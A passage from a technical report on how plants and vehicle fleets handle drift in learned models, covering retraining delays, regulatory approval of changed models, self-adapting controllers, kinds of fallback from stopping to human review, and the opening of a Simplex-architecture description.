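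Even real drift may not justify a new model. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, propose intervening when drift coincides with a measured loss of reliability. Their drift score averages KS and Jensen-Shannon results over the inputs. They measure reliability by calibration error and by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is no better than guessing). The possible interventions are retraining and recalibration. Recalibration takes fewer resources and corrects the model's stated probabilities without changing its ranking.

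| Drift score | Reliability still acceptable | Measured loss of reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Low | No action | No action |
| Moderate | No action | Recalibrate if the calibration error is too high |
| Severe | Retrain | Retrain and recalibrate |

The rule was tested on 1.35 million loans, predicting defaults year by year from 2010 to 2018. Retraining every year gave an average AUC of 0.661, the rule gave 0.641, and a model that never changed gave 0.608. With retraining priced at 5 units and recalibration at 1, annual retraining cost 45 units and the rule cost 12. The rule triggered one retraining and two recalibrations, which add up to only 7 units, so the 12 apparently includes the initial training. Reliability varied slightly less from year to year under the rule than under annual retraining, but the confidence intervals overlap widely.

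These results are encouraging about cost but are weak evidence for factories. The study uses one set of loan data and tests the rule on the same nine years used to choose the drift thresholds. It also assumes that each year's defaults are known before the next decision, whereas a plant may have to wait to learn whether its model's predictions were correct.

A more basic problem for an extrusion line is that the table prescribes retraining for severe drift and no action for low drift, whether or not the model still works. With a new lot of pellets, the drift score could stay low and the rule would trigger no action, however thick the pipe became. In a factory version, measured errors would have to trigger a diagnosis even when the drift score is low.

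## Why a corrected model takes hours to months

After a plant detects drift, engineers still have to collect data from the new conditions, label them with correct outputs and check them. They then have to train a new version, test it, get it approved and install it. *Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) gives a range of hours to weeks from detecting drift to installing a corrected model. It includes no measurements for this range, and its examples are services such as fraud detection and medical imaging. In plants and vehicles the delay can reach months, of which training usually takes only a few hours.

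### How long each step takes

Engineers can collect data only as fast as the process produces them. On the extrusion line, the temperature takes about half an hour to settle after each change, so testing a new lot of pellets at ten temperatures takes at least five hours, and some of the pipe made in that time will be scrap. A car developer who learns in March that a model misses pedestrians in heavy snow may have to wait until next winter for new recordings or send test cars to a colder country.

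Obtaining labels can take longer than collecting the data when the labels require laboratory tests or, for camera images, people to assign them. Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Operationalizing Machine Learning*, interviewed 18 engineers who keep learned models running in fields from banking to autonomous vehicles. Some could not retrain their models until someone had labelled fresh data, so their companies set up labelling teams. At one banking company, junior analysts did the labelling, but their labels often conflicted and the company did not know how to reconcile them.

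Engineers then look for faulty readings and wrong labels. Skipping this check saves little time, because a model trained on faulty data, such as images from a loose camera, soon needs retraining again.

Training itself is fairly quick. One engineer in the interviews needed three to four hours per run and started the next run as soon as the previous one finished. Other companies retrained as rarely as every few months, and nobody reported a scientific method for choosing the interval.

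Testing can take far longer, especially for vehicles. In the earlier low-sun limit example, engineers needed about 12,000 failure-free hours of low-sun driving. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day, 2% of it in low sun, collects 200 such hours a day, so it needs 60 days. Replaying recordings is much faster, but a recording can't show how other drivers would have reacted to the new model's driving.

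Many companies release a new version in stages, starting with a small share of machines or users. A manager in advertising told Shankar and colleagues that the whole process could take several months. At an autonomous vehicle company, changes waited in a queue for a standard evaluation, and an engineer there said the company would rather hold back a model than release a bad one. Faster computers have shortened training since these interviews in 2021 and 2022, but not the wait for labels, for winter or for results from the first machines to get the new version.

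### Liveline's automated cycle

Gu and colleagues at Liveline Technologies, a Michigan company, describe a factory system in which software carries out nearly all of these steps. The system has controlled polymer processes in several automotive plants since 2023 and manages more than 200 pairs of models on 10 production lines.

Each product on each line has its own process model and control model. The process model uses the last 120 time steps of signals such as barrel temperatures and screw speed to predict the next 30 steps of outputs such as melt temperature and part dimensions. The control model chooses the setpoints. It learns by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many actions and receives higher scores for better results. It tries these actions on the process model because trial and error on a real extruder would produce scrap and could damage the machine.

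The training order is therefore strict. If new pellets flow more easily but the process model still predicts the old flow, the control model would practise on a machine that no longer exists. A cycle has seven stages:

1. The software extracts sensor data, aligns the signals and removes outliers. It rejects 8–12% of the resulting data packages.
2. It trains several versions of the process model with different network designs.
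3. It tests them on production runs that it kept out of training, and selects the best. If none passes, it chooses different data and tries once more. After a second failure, it ends the cycle and leaves the process to a PID controller.
4. It trains several versions of the control model with different learning algorithms.
5. It tests these and selects the best. If none passes, the PID controller runs the process.
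6. It installs the successful models on controllers at the line. The PID controller keeps running in parallel.
7. Once a week, it checks every product's models and starts a new cycle where necessary.

A drop in performance, a change of equipment or enough new data can each start a retraining cycle. If only the control model has got worse, the software retrains it alone. Each model takes one to two hours to train, so a pair takes two to four. A product goes through 3.2 cycles per quarter on average. Worse performance triggers 32% of them, and equipment or process changes trigger the other 68%. Of the retrained models, 78% pass their tests.

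The data check in the first stage can itself delay a cycle. A data package needs at least 1,000 samples, and the software compares the middle half of the measurements with the specification range:

η = overlap of the two ranges / width of the specification range

For a pipe wall with a tolerance of 2.7 to 3.3 mm, measurements whose middle half lies between 2.9 and 3.1 mm give an η of 0.2/0.6, or 0.33. η must lie between a lower and an upper limit so that the control model learns from both good parts and parts near the edge of tolerance. A good fallback can make the lower limit harder to meet. If PID control keeps the middle half between 2.99 and 3.01 mm, η falls to 0.03, and the software may reject the data because the process was too steady.

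The control model's test score also includes the operators' habits:

score = 0.3 × reward + 0.2 × Cpk − 0.5 × deviation from the observed setpoints

The last term gives higher scores to models that stay close to what operators already do. In a six-month trial without this term at one plant, operators overrode 23% of the installed control models, although these had met every technical limit. That figure is doubtful because the trial covered 15 models, and no whole number out of 15 gives 23%. After drift, the term can penalise the right correction. If new pellets need a barrel 10 degrees cooler, a model that sets the lower temperature loses points unless operators have already made the same change.

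All the figures come from the company's internal dashboards, and no outside party has audited them. They also cover only polymer processes.

### Calculating the delay

Gu and colleagues do not report how long a product waits for its new models, but their figures allow an estimate. Assume that the weekly check detects the drift, that training a pair takes 3 hours, that 78% of attempts produce a pair that passes, and that a failed product waits for the next weekly check. If p is the chance of passing, the average number of failures before a success is (1 − p)/p. The average time from detection to return is then

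7 days × (1 − 0.78)/0.78 + 3 hours = 2.1 days

In 78% of cases, the new pair is ready within two to four hours, so most products never wait about two days. In 17%, the product waits about a week, and in the remaining 5%, two weeks or more.

Drift that starts at a random time also goes unnoticed for 3.5 days on average, half the interval between weekly checks. During those days the line runs on the outdated model, not on the fallback. The table shows how the estimate changes with the assumptions.

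| Assumption | Detection to return | Start of drift to return |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 2.1 days | 5.6 days |
| Training takes half as long | 2.0 days | 5.5 days |
| The two models must each pass, with a 78% chance each | 4.6 days | 8.1 days |
| A failed pair gets one immediate second attempt | 0.5 days | 4.0 days |
| Checks are daily instead of weekly | 0.4 days | 0.9 days |

Faster training would hardly help, while daily checks would remove most of the delay. However, the calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of passing. If a model failed because the new lot had not yet produced enough data, another attempt the next day would probably fail too.

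At 3.2 cycles per quarter, a 2.1-day delay per cycle adds up to 6.7 days, or about 7% of the quarter. The plant would spend less time than this on the fallback if the old model were still usable during some cycles. The estimate excludes waiting for laboratory results on the new data and for a person to approve each version, either of which would add time if required.

### When production is slow

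When a plant makes a product in small numbers, data collection takes up most of the delay. Gao and colleagues at the chemicals company Merck compared retraining schedules using five years of records on about 1,200 batches of a semiconductor chemical. Their random forest model predicts a batch's quality from its raw materials. During those five years, one supplier moved production to another site, which changed the data abruptly.

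The model needed about 100 batches for training, and more data improved it little. A computer can process such a small dataset almost immediately, but producing 100 new batches takes 25 to 33 weeks at three or four a week. Even fast production of such materials rarely exceeds ten batches a week.

The study called a prediction poor if its error exceeded half the distance between the upper and lower control limits, because a batch predicted to be exactly in the middle could then lie outside them. Without retraining, many errors were larger than the whole distance, and some were more than twice as large. Retraining every 100 batches helped only slightly. Retraining every 5 batches, or every nine to twelve days, reduced out-of-range predictions by about 80% in a direct comparison. In a broader benchmark that also varied the training data and the model's settings, poor predictions fell by only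 25–30% after the supplier's move and 10–15% under gradual drift.

Frequent retraining helps because the model can start adapting before a complete new dataset is available. If each retraining uses the latest 100 batches, the first one after the supplier's move includes 5 new batches and 95 old ones. The new batches make up half of the data after 13 to 17 weeks. Dropping old data suits a permanent change like this one, but Gao and colleagues expect a growing dataset to work better for seasonal patterns.

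The study also favors retraining on a fixed schedule over retraining after a drift alarm, because an alarm based on errors comes only after the model has made bad predictions. This is reasonable when retraining takes almost no resources. But retraining every 5 batches would have produced more than 200 versions in five years, and the study replayed old records without allowing any time for approval. If approval took two weeks, the next version would usually be ready before the plant could use the previous one.

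### Approval of a changed model

UN Regulation 156 covers vehicle software updates in countries that apply it. A manufacturer needs an audited process for managing updates, and before each one it must determine whether the new software affects any type-approved system. If the update changes something the approval covers, the manufacturer must ask the approval authority to extend the approval or grant a new one. Otherwise, it documents its assessment and releases the update. A retrainedperception network for automated lane keeping could easily need an extended or new approval, but a retrained map display normally would not. If an over-the-air update fails, the vehicle must return to the earlier version or enter a safe state.

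The United States does not require approval before such an update, but a safety defect leads to a recall, even if the remedy is only new software. In April 2025, an empty robotaxi operated by Zoox, an Amazon subsidiary, collided in Las Vegas with a car approaching slowly from the side, after wrongly predicting how the car would move. Zoox paused all its driverless operations while it investigated and prepared an update. By the time it announced a recall of 270 vehicles in early May, it had updated them and resumed driverless trips. Although the correction took less than a month, the company had no second driving system that could carry passengers in the meantime.

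For factory machines, the main legal question is whether a change counts as a substantial modification. The EU Machinery Regulation defines this as a physical or digital change after the sale that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk. The change must also make further protection necessary, such as a guard that requires changes to the existing safety control system. Whoever makes such a modification takes on the manufacturer's duties, including a new conformity assessment.

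Retraining the extruder's setpoint model normally doesn't meet these conditions, because the temperature trip still limits the hazard. Retraining a robot to pick up knives as well might meet them if the robot then needs a new guard. Retraining that the manufacturer planned from the start is not a substantial modification, so manufacturers have good reason to describe in advance the changes they expect. They still have to show that the planned changes are safe.

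Medicine factories may face stricter rules. The European Commission and PIC/S, an international association of medicines inspectorates, have consulted on *Annex 22*, a draft addition to the EU's rules for manufacturing medicines. It would apply to AI that directly affects patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It would permit only static models, which do not change during operation, and only if they always give the same output for the same input. After any change to the model, the system or the process, the company would have to assess whether to retest the model and fully justify any decision not to.

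This duty also covers changes to the objects the model examines. If a factory switches to a different glass vial, it has to assess its inspection model again, even if the model has not changed. A consultant's case in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* shows why. A company graded the risk of production incidents with a model that had learned from a site making sterile products. At a packaging site, the model did not find words such as "sterile" and graded every incident as low or medium risk, including some that were high-risk. The company now requires a formal assessment before anyone uses the model at a new site.

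The draft's rules on test data can lengthen the delay. Developers must not have access to the test data, and the final test generally cannot use physical objects already used in training. Suppose a medicine is made at the same pace as Merck's chemical, 3.5 batches a week, and a new model needs 100 fresh batches for training and 30 more for testing. The test batches extend the wait from 29 weeks to 37. PIC/S also wants a process to verify the test labels, for example through several independent experts, and acceptance limits at least as high as the performance of the process the model replaces.

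The draft of Annex 22 may still change. The European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026) counted about 1,300 comments and expected to publish the final version by the end of 2026, but in autumn 2026 it was still a draft. According to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*, EMA is reconsidering the exclusion of models that adapt or give variable outputs, and it scheduled a workshop on the annex for the summer. An interviewee in Cell & Gene (2026) said the drafting group has to decide whether to judge a model by its effect on the product rather than by its type.

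### Models that adapt during operation

A model that corrected itself during operation would seem to need none of these steps. *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (Lemmel, Wendel Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes such a controller for simulated walking robots. The controller updates itself after every control step, without a person supplying correct answers.

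The controller is an ensemble, a group of networks that solve the same task. Each network receives a different random selection of the sensor readings, so a faulty sensor confuses only the networks that use it. Every network proposes an action together with a variance, which is larger when the network is less sure. The controller combines the proposals one after another. If the result so far is m with variance v, and the next network proposes a with variance w, the new result is

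m + k·(a − m), with k = v / (v + w)

Suppose the result so far is 10 with variance 1, and a network with a faulty sensor outputs 20 with variance 9. Then k is 0.1, and the result moves only to 11. The controller treats the final result as the correct answer and adjusts all the networks towards it, giving the most weight to those with the highest variance.

Lemmel and colleagues tried this on three kinds of sensor fault. In the first test, a constant error in one joint sensor left a four-legged robot unable to walk. With the updates, ensembles whose networks each saw about 50% or 70% of the readings recovered nearly their original performance over 100 episodes. They did not recover without the updates, and an ensemble whose networks saw all the readings failed even with them. In the second test, one joint sensor always read zero, and the robot recovered only partly. In the third, the noise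 in two readings grew steadily, and the updates let a running robot travel considerably further before it collapsed. The study did not test several different faults at once or use a physical robot.

Even the successful recovery took time, and the robot could not walk when the recovery began. A simulated robot can fall repeatedly while it learns, but a car or a robot arm would need another controller during that period.

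The method also works only if some of the networks are still right. When a new lot of pellets changes the flow, every sensor on the extruder works correctly, but all the networks share an outdated relation between temperature and flow. They would all output the same wrong setpoint and then train each other to keep producing it. A measurement of the finished pipe could correct them, but the controller would have to wait for it like any other model.

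False confidence causes a similar problem. If the network with the faulty sensor in the example had output a variance of 1 instead of 9, k would be 0.5 and the result would move to 15. The other networks would then learn from this error. Jourdan and colleagues found false confidence in several of their gas-sensor models.

Each update also creates a new version of the model, which weakens the evidence from earlier tests. A controller that updates ten times a second produces 36,000 versions an hour. Nobody can approve the later versions in advance without a proven limit on what the updates can change.

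*ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026) proposes such a limit for systems that keep learning. The developer and the approving body would agree in advance on a range of permitted changes, similar to the plans the US Food and Drug Administration accepts for medical devices. If the system's surroundings changed beyond the conditions covered by the original approval, it would need a new certificate or a revised operating domain. The paper is a company's draft and contains no measurements.

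Testing the allowed adjustments in advance works best when only a few values can change. If an extruder's software may correct a thermocouple reading by up to five degrees in either direction, engineers can test both extremes and several values in between. A network with thousands of adjustable parameters has far too many combinations to test this way. A plant could therefore let the software adjust the thermocouple correction continuously but still put changes to the network through the full retraining cycle.

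## Kinds of fallback, from stopping to continued operation

Retraining can take weeks, and even a model that adapts during operation needs another controller while it recovers. The fallback determines how much a plant or vehicle fleet can do in that time, from nothing to nearly all its normal work. The table lists the main kinds of fallback, roughly in order of how much work continues.

| Fallback | What it needs | How long it can run | When it is unsafe |
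|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | A state that stays harmless after the stop | Indefinitely without power, otherwise until the energy runs out | The process must keep moving, cooling or balancing, or the stopped machine blocks others |
| Slow down | Errors that do less harm at low speed | Hours to weeks | Motorway traffic, or material that spoils when it stays hot too long |
| Restrict the operating domain | A boundary that the machine can recognise | Until a corrected model arrives | Conditions change before the machine can leave them |
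| PID control or fixed rules | Working sensors and suitable settings | Indefinitely, with adjustments | The task needs perception, or conditions are far from those of the tuning |
| Model-based control | Equations whose constants match the machine | As long as the constants stay correct | The constants have changed unnoticed |
| Older or second learned model | Different training data or different inputs | Until it drifts too | Both models make the same mistake |
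| People | Enough trained staff and enough time per decision | Indefinitely, if shifts are fully staffed | Decisions are due within seconds, or cases arrive faster than staff can handle them |

A plant can also use several of these fallbacks in turn. A robot might stop at once, then restart slowly under fixed rules and work that way for a month.

### When stopping is safe

Cutting the power is the simplest fallback, and it is safe if the machine then stays harmless by itself. A press with a spring-applied brake meets this condition, because the springs hold the press still without power and the half-formed part can be left in place.

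Many processes do not become safe when the power is cut. If a chemical reaction gives off heat, a power cut can stop the cooling and stirring, and the mixture may heat up until the vessel bursts. Operators have to keep the cooling running or add a substance that ends the reaction. Molten glass that sets inside a furnace can ruin it, and an aircraft has to keep flying until it lands. In such cases, even stopping requires a working controller with its own energy supply.

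A robot arm can usually stop, but the right way to stop depends on what it is holding. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this in simulation with a model that turns camera images and written instructions into arm movements. The original model began a task, such as putting a bottle on a rack, and a version trained not to do that task took over partway through. Several of these versions finished the task anyway, and some did not finish it but dropped the bottle.

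The researchers then trained a version to hold the arm still and leave the gripper as it was. After taking over, it completed the unwanted task in 1.3% of trials, compared with 99.7% for the original model, and it dropped nothing. But they used this method only for tasks where a scripted hold had already worked. Holding still would be the wrong response if the gripper were inside a hot oven.

### Stopping a walking robot

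A humanoid robot falls over if it loses power while walking. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) examines what this means for certification. The researchers, who work at Siemens, built a 3 by 1.5 metre cell in which a Unitree G1 humanoid carried a small cube between two stations. A light curtain, a row of beams that detects anyone who crosses it, guarded the open side.

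In an ordinary machine, a safety controller stops the motors by opening two contactors. In a Siemens reference design, the whole chain from the emergency-stop button to the contactors has about 7 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, which is low enough for SIL 3. The humanoid cell has no such contactors. Its safety controller sends a wireless signal, and the robot's balancing software must stop the robot and keep it upright. Nobody has established a failure rate for that software, and the onboard computer that receives the signal has no safety rating. The failure rate of the complete chain is therefore unknown, however reliable the light curtain is.

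Ding and colleagues tested what happens when the robot loses contact with the safety controller. They interrupted the connection in four ways, three times each, for example by disconnecting an antenna or switching off the wireless access point. In all 12 trials, the robot reached a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. The result is encouraging, but 12 successes in a row are still compatible with a failure probability of up to 22%. The researchers do not claim certification, and they left stopping distances, false stops and availability to a later study.

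The stopping time also determines how far away people must be. It depends on the robot's stride, because a robot with one foot in the air must put that foot down before it can stand still, and stopping too abruptly can make it fall. The worst-case response calculated in the study is about 1.1 seconds. At the standard walking speed of 1.6 m/s, a person covers 1.8 m in that time, which is more than the width of the cell. In 1.3 seconds, the longest stop in the trials, the person covers 2.1 m. The robot may also be walking towards the person, which increases the separation needed.

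Even after the robot has stopped, it needs power and working software to stay upright. If a repair takes longer than the battery lasts, someone has to support the robot or get it to sit down.

### The minimal risk condition on the road

A car stays upright without power, so its minimal risk condition is usually a stop. Whether that stop is safe depends on where the car is and what has just happened.

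In October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. According to the company's recall report, the software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. The car should have stayed where it was, although pulling over is a sensible response to many other faults. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and the company recalled its cars to change the software.

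A different problem arose in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to more than 130,000 customers and switched off traffic lights. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had more than 800 cars in the Bay Area, according to Jacobs in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops and crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But a car sometimes requests confirmation from remote staff before it goes. So many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and some waited in the road for an answer. Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

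Waiting for an answer at an unclear junction is cautious and does little harm when one car does it, but hundreds of cars doing it on the same evening block the city. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, summarising a Fast Company investigation, reports nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or more. Six cars blocked a junction at Fisherman's Wharf, and seven blocked a road at Alamo Square. One car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and firefighters on their way to the substation spent several minutes freeing another car. People had to move about 60 cars by hand.

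A calculation with invented figures shows why a blackout has such a large effect. Suppose each of 800 cars normally stops for two minutes once every ten hours. On average, fewer than three are then standing at any moment, and they are scattered over the city:

800 × 2 / 600 = 2.7

If a blackout makes each car stop once every half hour, 53 cars are stopped at any moment, even if staff respond as quickly as before. If each response takes ten minutes, about 200 are stopped, because each car is then stopped for ten minutes out of every 40. A safety case based on one car at a time would not show this effect.

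Clearing such a blockage is also harder than freeing individual cars. Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have to move particular cars first. That is difficult if the remote assistance system treats every car as independent. According to Smart Cities Dive, Waymo eventually told its fleet to pull over and park, then brought the cars back to their depots in waves. It later began updating its software to give the cars more information about regional power failures.

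On 4 July 2026, about a dozen Waymo cars got stuck in San Francisco after a fireworks display near the Golden Gate Bridge. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* attributes this to traffic, crowds and unexpected road closures that left the cars with nowhere to go. Some stood so long that their batteries ran out, and tow trucks had to remove several cars. A car with an empty battery is safe enough standing still, but it can't make way for an ambulance. Popa (2026), in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*, reports that one car also drove over a lit firework and caught fire. SlashGear mentions no injuries.

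### Slowing down and restricting the operating domain

Slowing down gives every other safeguard more time. A car that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 163 m to stop from 130 km/h but about 41 m from 65 km/h, because the braking distance grows with the square of the speed. On a busy motorway, however, a car travelling at half the normal speed is itself a hazard.

Low speed can also cause trouble in a factory. If an extruder's barrel holds 5 kg of plastic and the line makes 100 kg an hour, the plastic spends three minutes in the barrel. At 25 kg an hour it spends 12 minutes there, which may be long enough for heat-sensitive PVC to decompose. Operators then also have to lower the barrel temperature or switch to a different material.

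Restricting the operating domain lets a machine work normally wherever the model is still reliable. Popa (2026), in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*, reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026 after its cars had driven into construction zones. The order left other roads open to Waymo's cars, and the company then paused freeway rides in all its markets. Such a fallback can last a long time. According to Slashdot's *Waymo Robotaxis Pulled From Freeways Indefinitely* (2026), the order followed a recall of nearly 3,800 vehicles in June and later software changes. SlashGear also reports that Waymo paused highway rides nationwide in 2026 while it improved how its software handled construction zones.

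A ban on all freeways is much broader than the fault, but a car can tell from its map which roads are freeways. To avoid only the construction zones, it would have to recognise them reliably, which was the problem. Similarly, a plant operator can follow the rule "use the model only for pellets from lot 41", but "use it only for pellets that flow normally" requires a measurement that the plant may not have.

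### Conventional controllers

PID control is the usual long-running fallback in process plants, as in Liveline's system. The PID loops can run on setpoints from an engineer's recipe for as long as the sensors and heaters work.

The recipe may be out of date for the same reason as the learned model. Suppose a new lot of pellets flows 10% faster at the old temperature and pressure. The PID loops hold both exactly, but the pipe wall still thickens from 3.0 to 3.3 mm. A fixed rule can correct this without data on the material. At a constant pipe diameter, wall thickness is roughly proportional to flow divided by the speed at which the line pulls the pipe, so pulling 10% faster restores 3.0 mm. The rule needs a thickness gauge, and it fails if the new plastic sets too slowly for the higher speed.

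PID control cannot replace perception. In a car, it can steer along a given path but cannot find the lane or detect a pedestrian. It also handles conflicting goals poorly, because each loop corrects only its own measurement.

Model-based control uses equations to predict what each command will do. In model predictive control, the controller calculates the best series of commands for the next few seconds or minutes, applies the first one and repeats the calculation with new measurements. The calculation can account for several limits at once, such as a maximum pressure and a minimum temperature.

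Its equations can also drift, but engineers can often correct them with far less data than a neural network needs. The extruder's flow formula has three constants for each plastic, A, B and n. Measuring the flow at two pressures and the same temperature gives n. One more measurement at a different temperature gives B, and A then follows from any of the three measurements. Since the pressure settles in seconds and the temperature in about half an hour, an engineer could get a first estimate within an hour by weighing the pipe. Noisy measurements would need more repetitions, and the formula omits many effects that the learned model may have captured.

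### An older or second learned model

Going back to the previous version of a model is quick, because engineers have already tested and installed it. This helps if the latest update introduced a fault, but rarely helps against drift, since the previous version was trained on even older data. Seasonal changes are an exception, because last summer's model may suit this summer better than the one from spring.

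A second model helps more if it uses different inputs. *Hierarchical Fallback Architecture for High Risk Online Machine Learning Inference* (Polleti, Sassi Del Sant and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system at Trustly, a payments company that estimates fraud risk from bank data. If part of the data is unavailable, the system switches to a model trained without it. If all these models are unavailable, a small model built into the main software takes over, which happens for less than 0.00001% of payments. Measured by how well the models find the rare fraudulent payments, performance fell by at most about 9% for a model without the missing data and 58% for the built-in model. Trustly's own staff reported these figures.

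An extruder could use the same approach with a setpoint model trained without the melt-pressure sensor. But the number of possible models grows quickly. Three groups of inputs have six incomplete combinations, and ten have 2¹⁰ − 2, or 1,022. Polleti and colleagues give the number for N groups as N!, which is correct for three groups but far too high for ten. They recommend keeping only the few models that perform clearly better than the alternatives.

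This method covers missing or faulty data, but it doesn't help when new pellets change the relation between temperature and flow, because the model without the pressure sensor is then as outdated as the main one.

### Choosing among several fallbacks

In 2022, Lecerf, Yemdji Tchassi and colleagues (2022), in *Automatically Learning Fallback Strategies with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios*, trained a car to learn an alternative strategy in advance. In their simulation, the car had to turn left across oncoming traffic. The best strategy was to accelerate and pass in front of the first oncoming car. To obtain a different one, the researchers trained a second program with a penalty for driving at similar speeds:

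penalty = 1 / (difference in speed pattern + 0.1)

The second program was penalized 10 points for driving identically to the first, twice the penalty for a collision. It learned to slow down and pass between the oncoming cars. When the researchers enlarged the collision zone around the first of these cars by 50%, to represent less certain sensing, the fast strategy led to a collision but the slow one still worked. They left switching between the two strategies for later research.

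Kim, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Library CBF*, address this choice with a library of fallback manoeuvres, most of them designed by engineers. Several times a second, their program:

1. simulates each manoeuvre for the next few seconds from the present position;
2. discards those that would hit something;
3. works out, for each remaining manoeuvre, which commands would keep it available;
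4. selects the manoeuvre that leaves the widest choice of commands;
5. applies the command from that range that is closest to what the normal controller requested.

If no manoeuvre qualifies, the program uses the one with the largest safety margin, without a guarantee that it will work.

The main road test placed one or two obstacles on a patch of ice on a simulated three-lane road. The car drove at 10 m/s, or 36 km/h, and learned of the low friction only when it reached the ice. The ice reduced the friction coefficient μ from 1 to 0.25. With ideal braking on all wheels, the stopping distance is

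v² / (2·μ·g)

where v is the speed and g is 9.8 m/s². This gives 5 m on the normal road and 20 m on the ice. The simulated car braked only with its rear wheels, so it needed even more. Its library contained full braking, a lane change to the left, a lane change to the right and the normal controller.

| Fallback on the icy road | Failures in 100 trials |
|---|---|
| Braking only, four methods | 62 to 78 |
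| Left lane change only, four methods | 30 to 76 |
| Right lane change only, four methods | 14 to 82 |
| Library, smallest immediate change to the command | 34 |
| Library, widest choice of commands | 0 |

No single manoeuvre could work every time, because braking was too weak on the ice and the obstacles sometimes blocked the lane that a fixed lane change would use. The version that had several manoeuvres but always made the smallest immediate change still failed in 34 trials. Kim and colleagues suggest that this rule can leave the car with too few possible commands when conditions change. The new method had no failures and took 6 milliseconds per step. An older method with several fallbacks also had no failures, but it took 494 milliseconds per step, while the normal controller issued a new command every 50.

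Low speed could partly make up for a poor fallback. In a separate test with six obstacle layouts, the highest passing speed was 2.75 m/s with braking alone and 5 m/s with a single lane change. The library passed at 10 m/s, the highest speed tested.

The study also simulated a hospital robot in a narrow corridor with approaching stretchers. The stretchers moved faster than the robot and filled the corridor, so it could not avoid them by stopping or retreating. With a library of fallbacks that included entering nearby rooms, the robot reached its goal in 86 of 100 trials, compared with 14 for the best method with a single fallback.

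These results support having several fallbacks, but they do not show that the library is safe enough for a real car. With no failures in 100 trials, the failure probability could still be as high as about 3%. The researchers also switched off obstacle avoidance in the normal controller so that the fallback would have to act, which probably made dangerous situations much more common than in ordinary driving. A three-second prediction does not guarantee safety after those three seconds. The physical tests used a small wheeled robot and a drone.

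### Handing over to people

People can often handle cases that confuse a model, but they work at a limited rate. Suppose an inspector can judge 60 doubtful weld images an hour. If images arrive at random and the time per image varies randomly, the average time from arrival to decision is

1 / (60 − arrivals per hour)

in hours. With 30 images an hour, a decision takes two minutes on average. With 54 it takes ten minutes, and with 59 a full hour. If the line makes 600 welds an hour and the model is normally unsure about 5% of them, the inspector copes easily. If drift raises the share to 20%, 120 images arrive every hour, and after an eight-hour shift 480 are still waiting. The Waymo backlog arose in a similar way, because the blackout that confused the cars also multiplied the requests to remote staff.

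Wang and Rachev model this problem mathematically. They assume that tasks arrive at random and that the model gives each a risk score s between 0 and 1. The expected cost of letting the model decide is 50s² in normal operation and 100s² during drift. A human review costs 2 and also delays every task behind it. The best policy is to send a task to a person when

expected cost of a model error ≥ cost of the review + cost of the added delay

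With no queue and no delay cost, the threshold is s = 0.20 in normal operation and 0.14 during drift. If the added delay costs 10, the thresholds rise to 0.49 and 0.35. Staff should therefore review more cases when the model gets worse and fewer when the queue grows. Drift worsens the model and lengthens the queue at the same time, so Wang and Rachev can prove that the threshold falls only by assuming that the higher cost of errors outweighs the higher cost of delay.

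The paper tests the policy in a simulation of content moderation with ten tasks a minute and five reviewers. Each reviewer handles 1.2 tasks a minute, for a total of six, although the paper gives 7.5.

| Policy | Severe errors | Average cost | Average number of tasks in the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 40.85% | 58.4 | 0.22 |
| Adjusts to the queue only | 4.65% | 27.0 | 5.78 |
| Adjusts to the queue and to drift | 2.54% | 26.1 | 6.14 |

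Most of the improvement comes from using the reviewers' time. The fixed threshold is a weak basis for comparison because it left the queue almost empty, so the five reviewers had little to do while the model made severe errors. Using information about drift nearly halved the remaining severe errors but reduced the cost by less than 4%. The simulation also assumes that reviewers never make mistakes or get tired, and that the system detects drift as soon as it begins.

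The model's capacity limit is more useful for a plant. Reviewers must be able to handle more cases than the long-run average number they need to review to keep errors acceptable. Otherwise, the queue grows without limit or staff let unsafe cases through. In the simulation, drift lasts only five minutes on average, so cases from a short surge can wait until the model recovers. In a factory that needs three weeks to retrain, staff must have enough capacity for the workload during drift, because the calm period comes too late to clear the backlog.

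For the weld inspector, that means 120 images an hour instead of 60. The plant could add a second inspector and a little spare capacity, or slow the line from 600 to 250 welds an hour, which would cut the doubtful images to 50 an hour. Neither option would work for an extruder's screw speed or a car's brakes, where a person has only seconds to respond and an automatic fallback has to act first.

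## How control passes to the fallback

An automatic fallback for a robot arm or a car may have only milliseconds to take over. If control passes too late, the fallback can no longer correct the situation, but switching too early needlessly loses the benefit of the learned model.

### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture is a common design for such a switch. It has four parts:

- The learned controller normally runs the machine. It performs well, but nobody has proved that it is safe.
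- The verified controller is the fallback. It is simpler and usually less efficient, but engineers can analyse how it behaves.
- The runtime monitor checks the state of the machine many times a second.
- The switching rule determines which controller's command reaches the actuator, and when the learned controller may resume.

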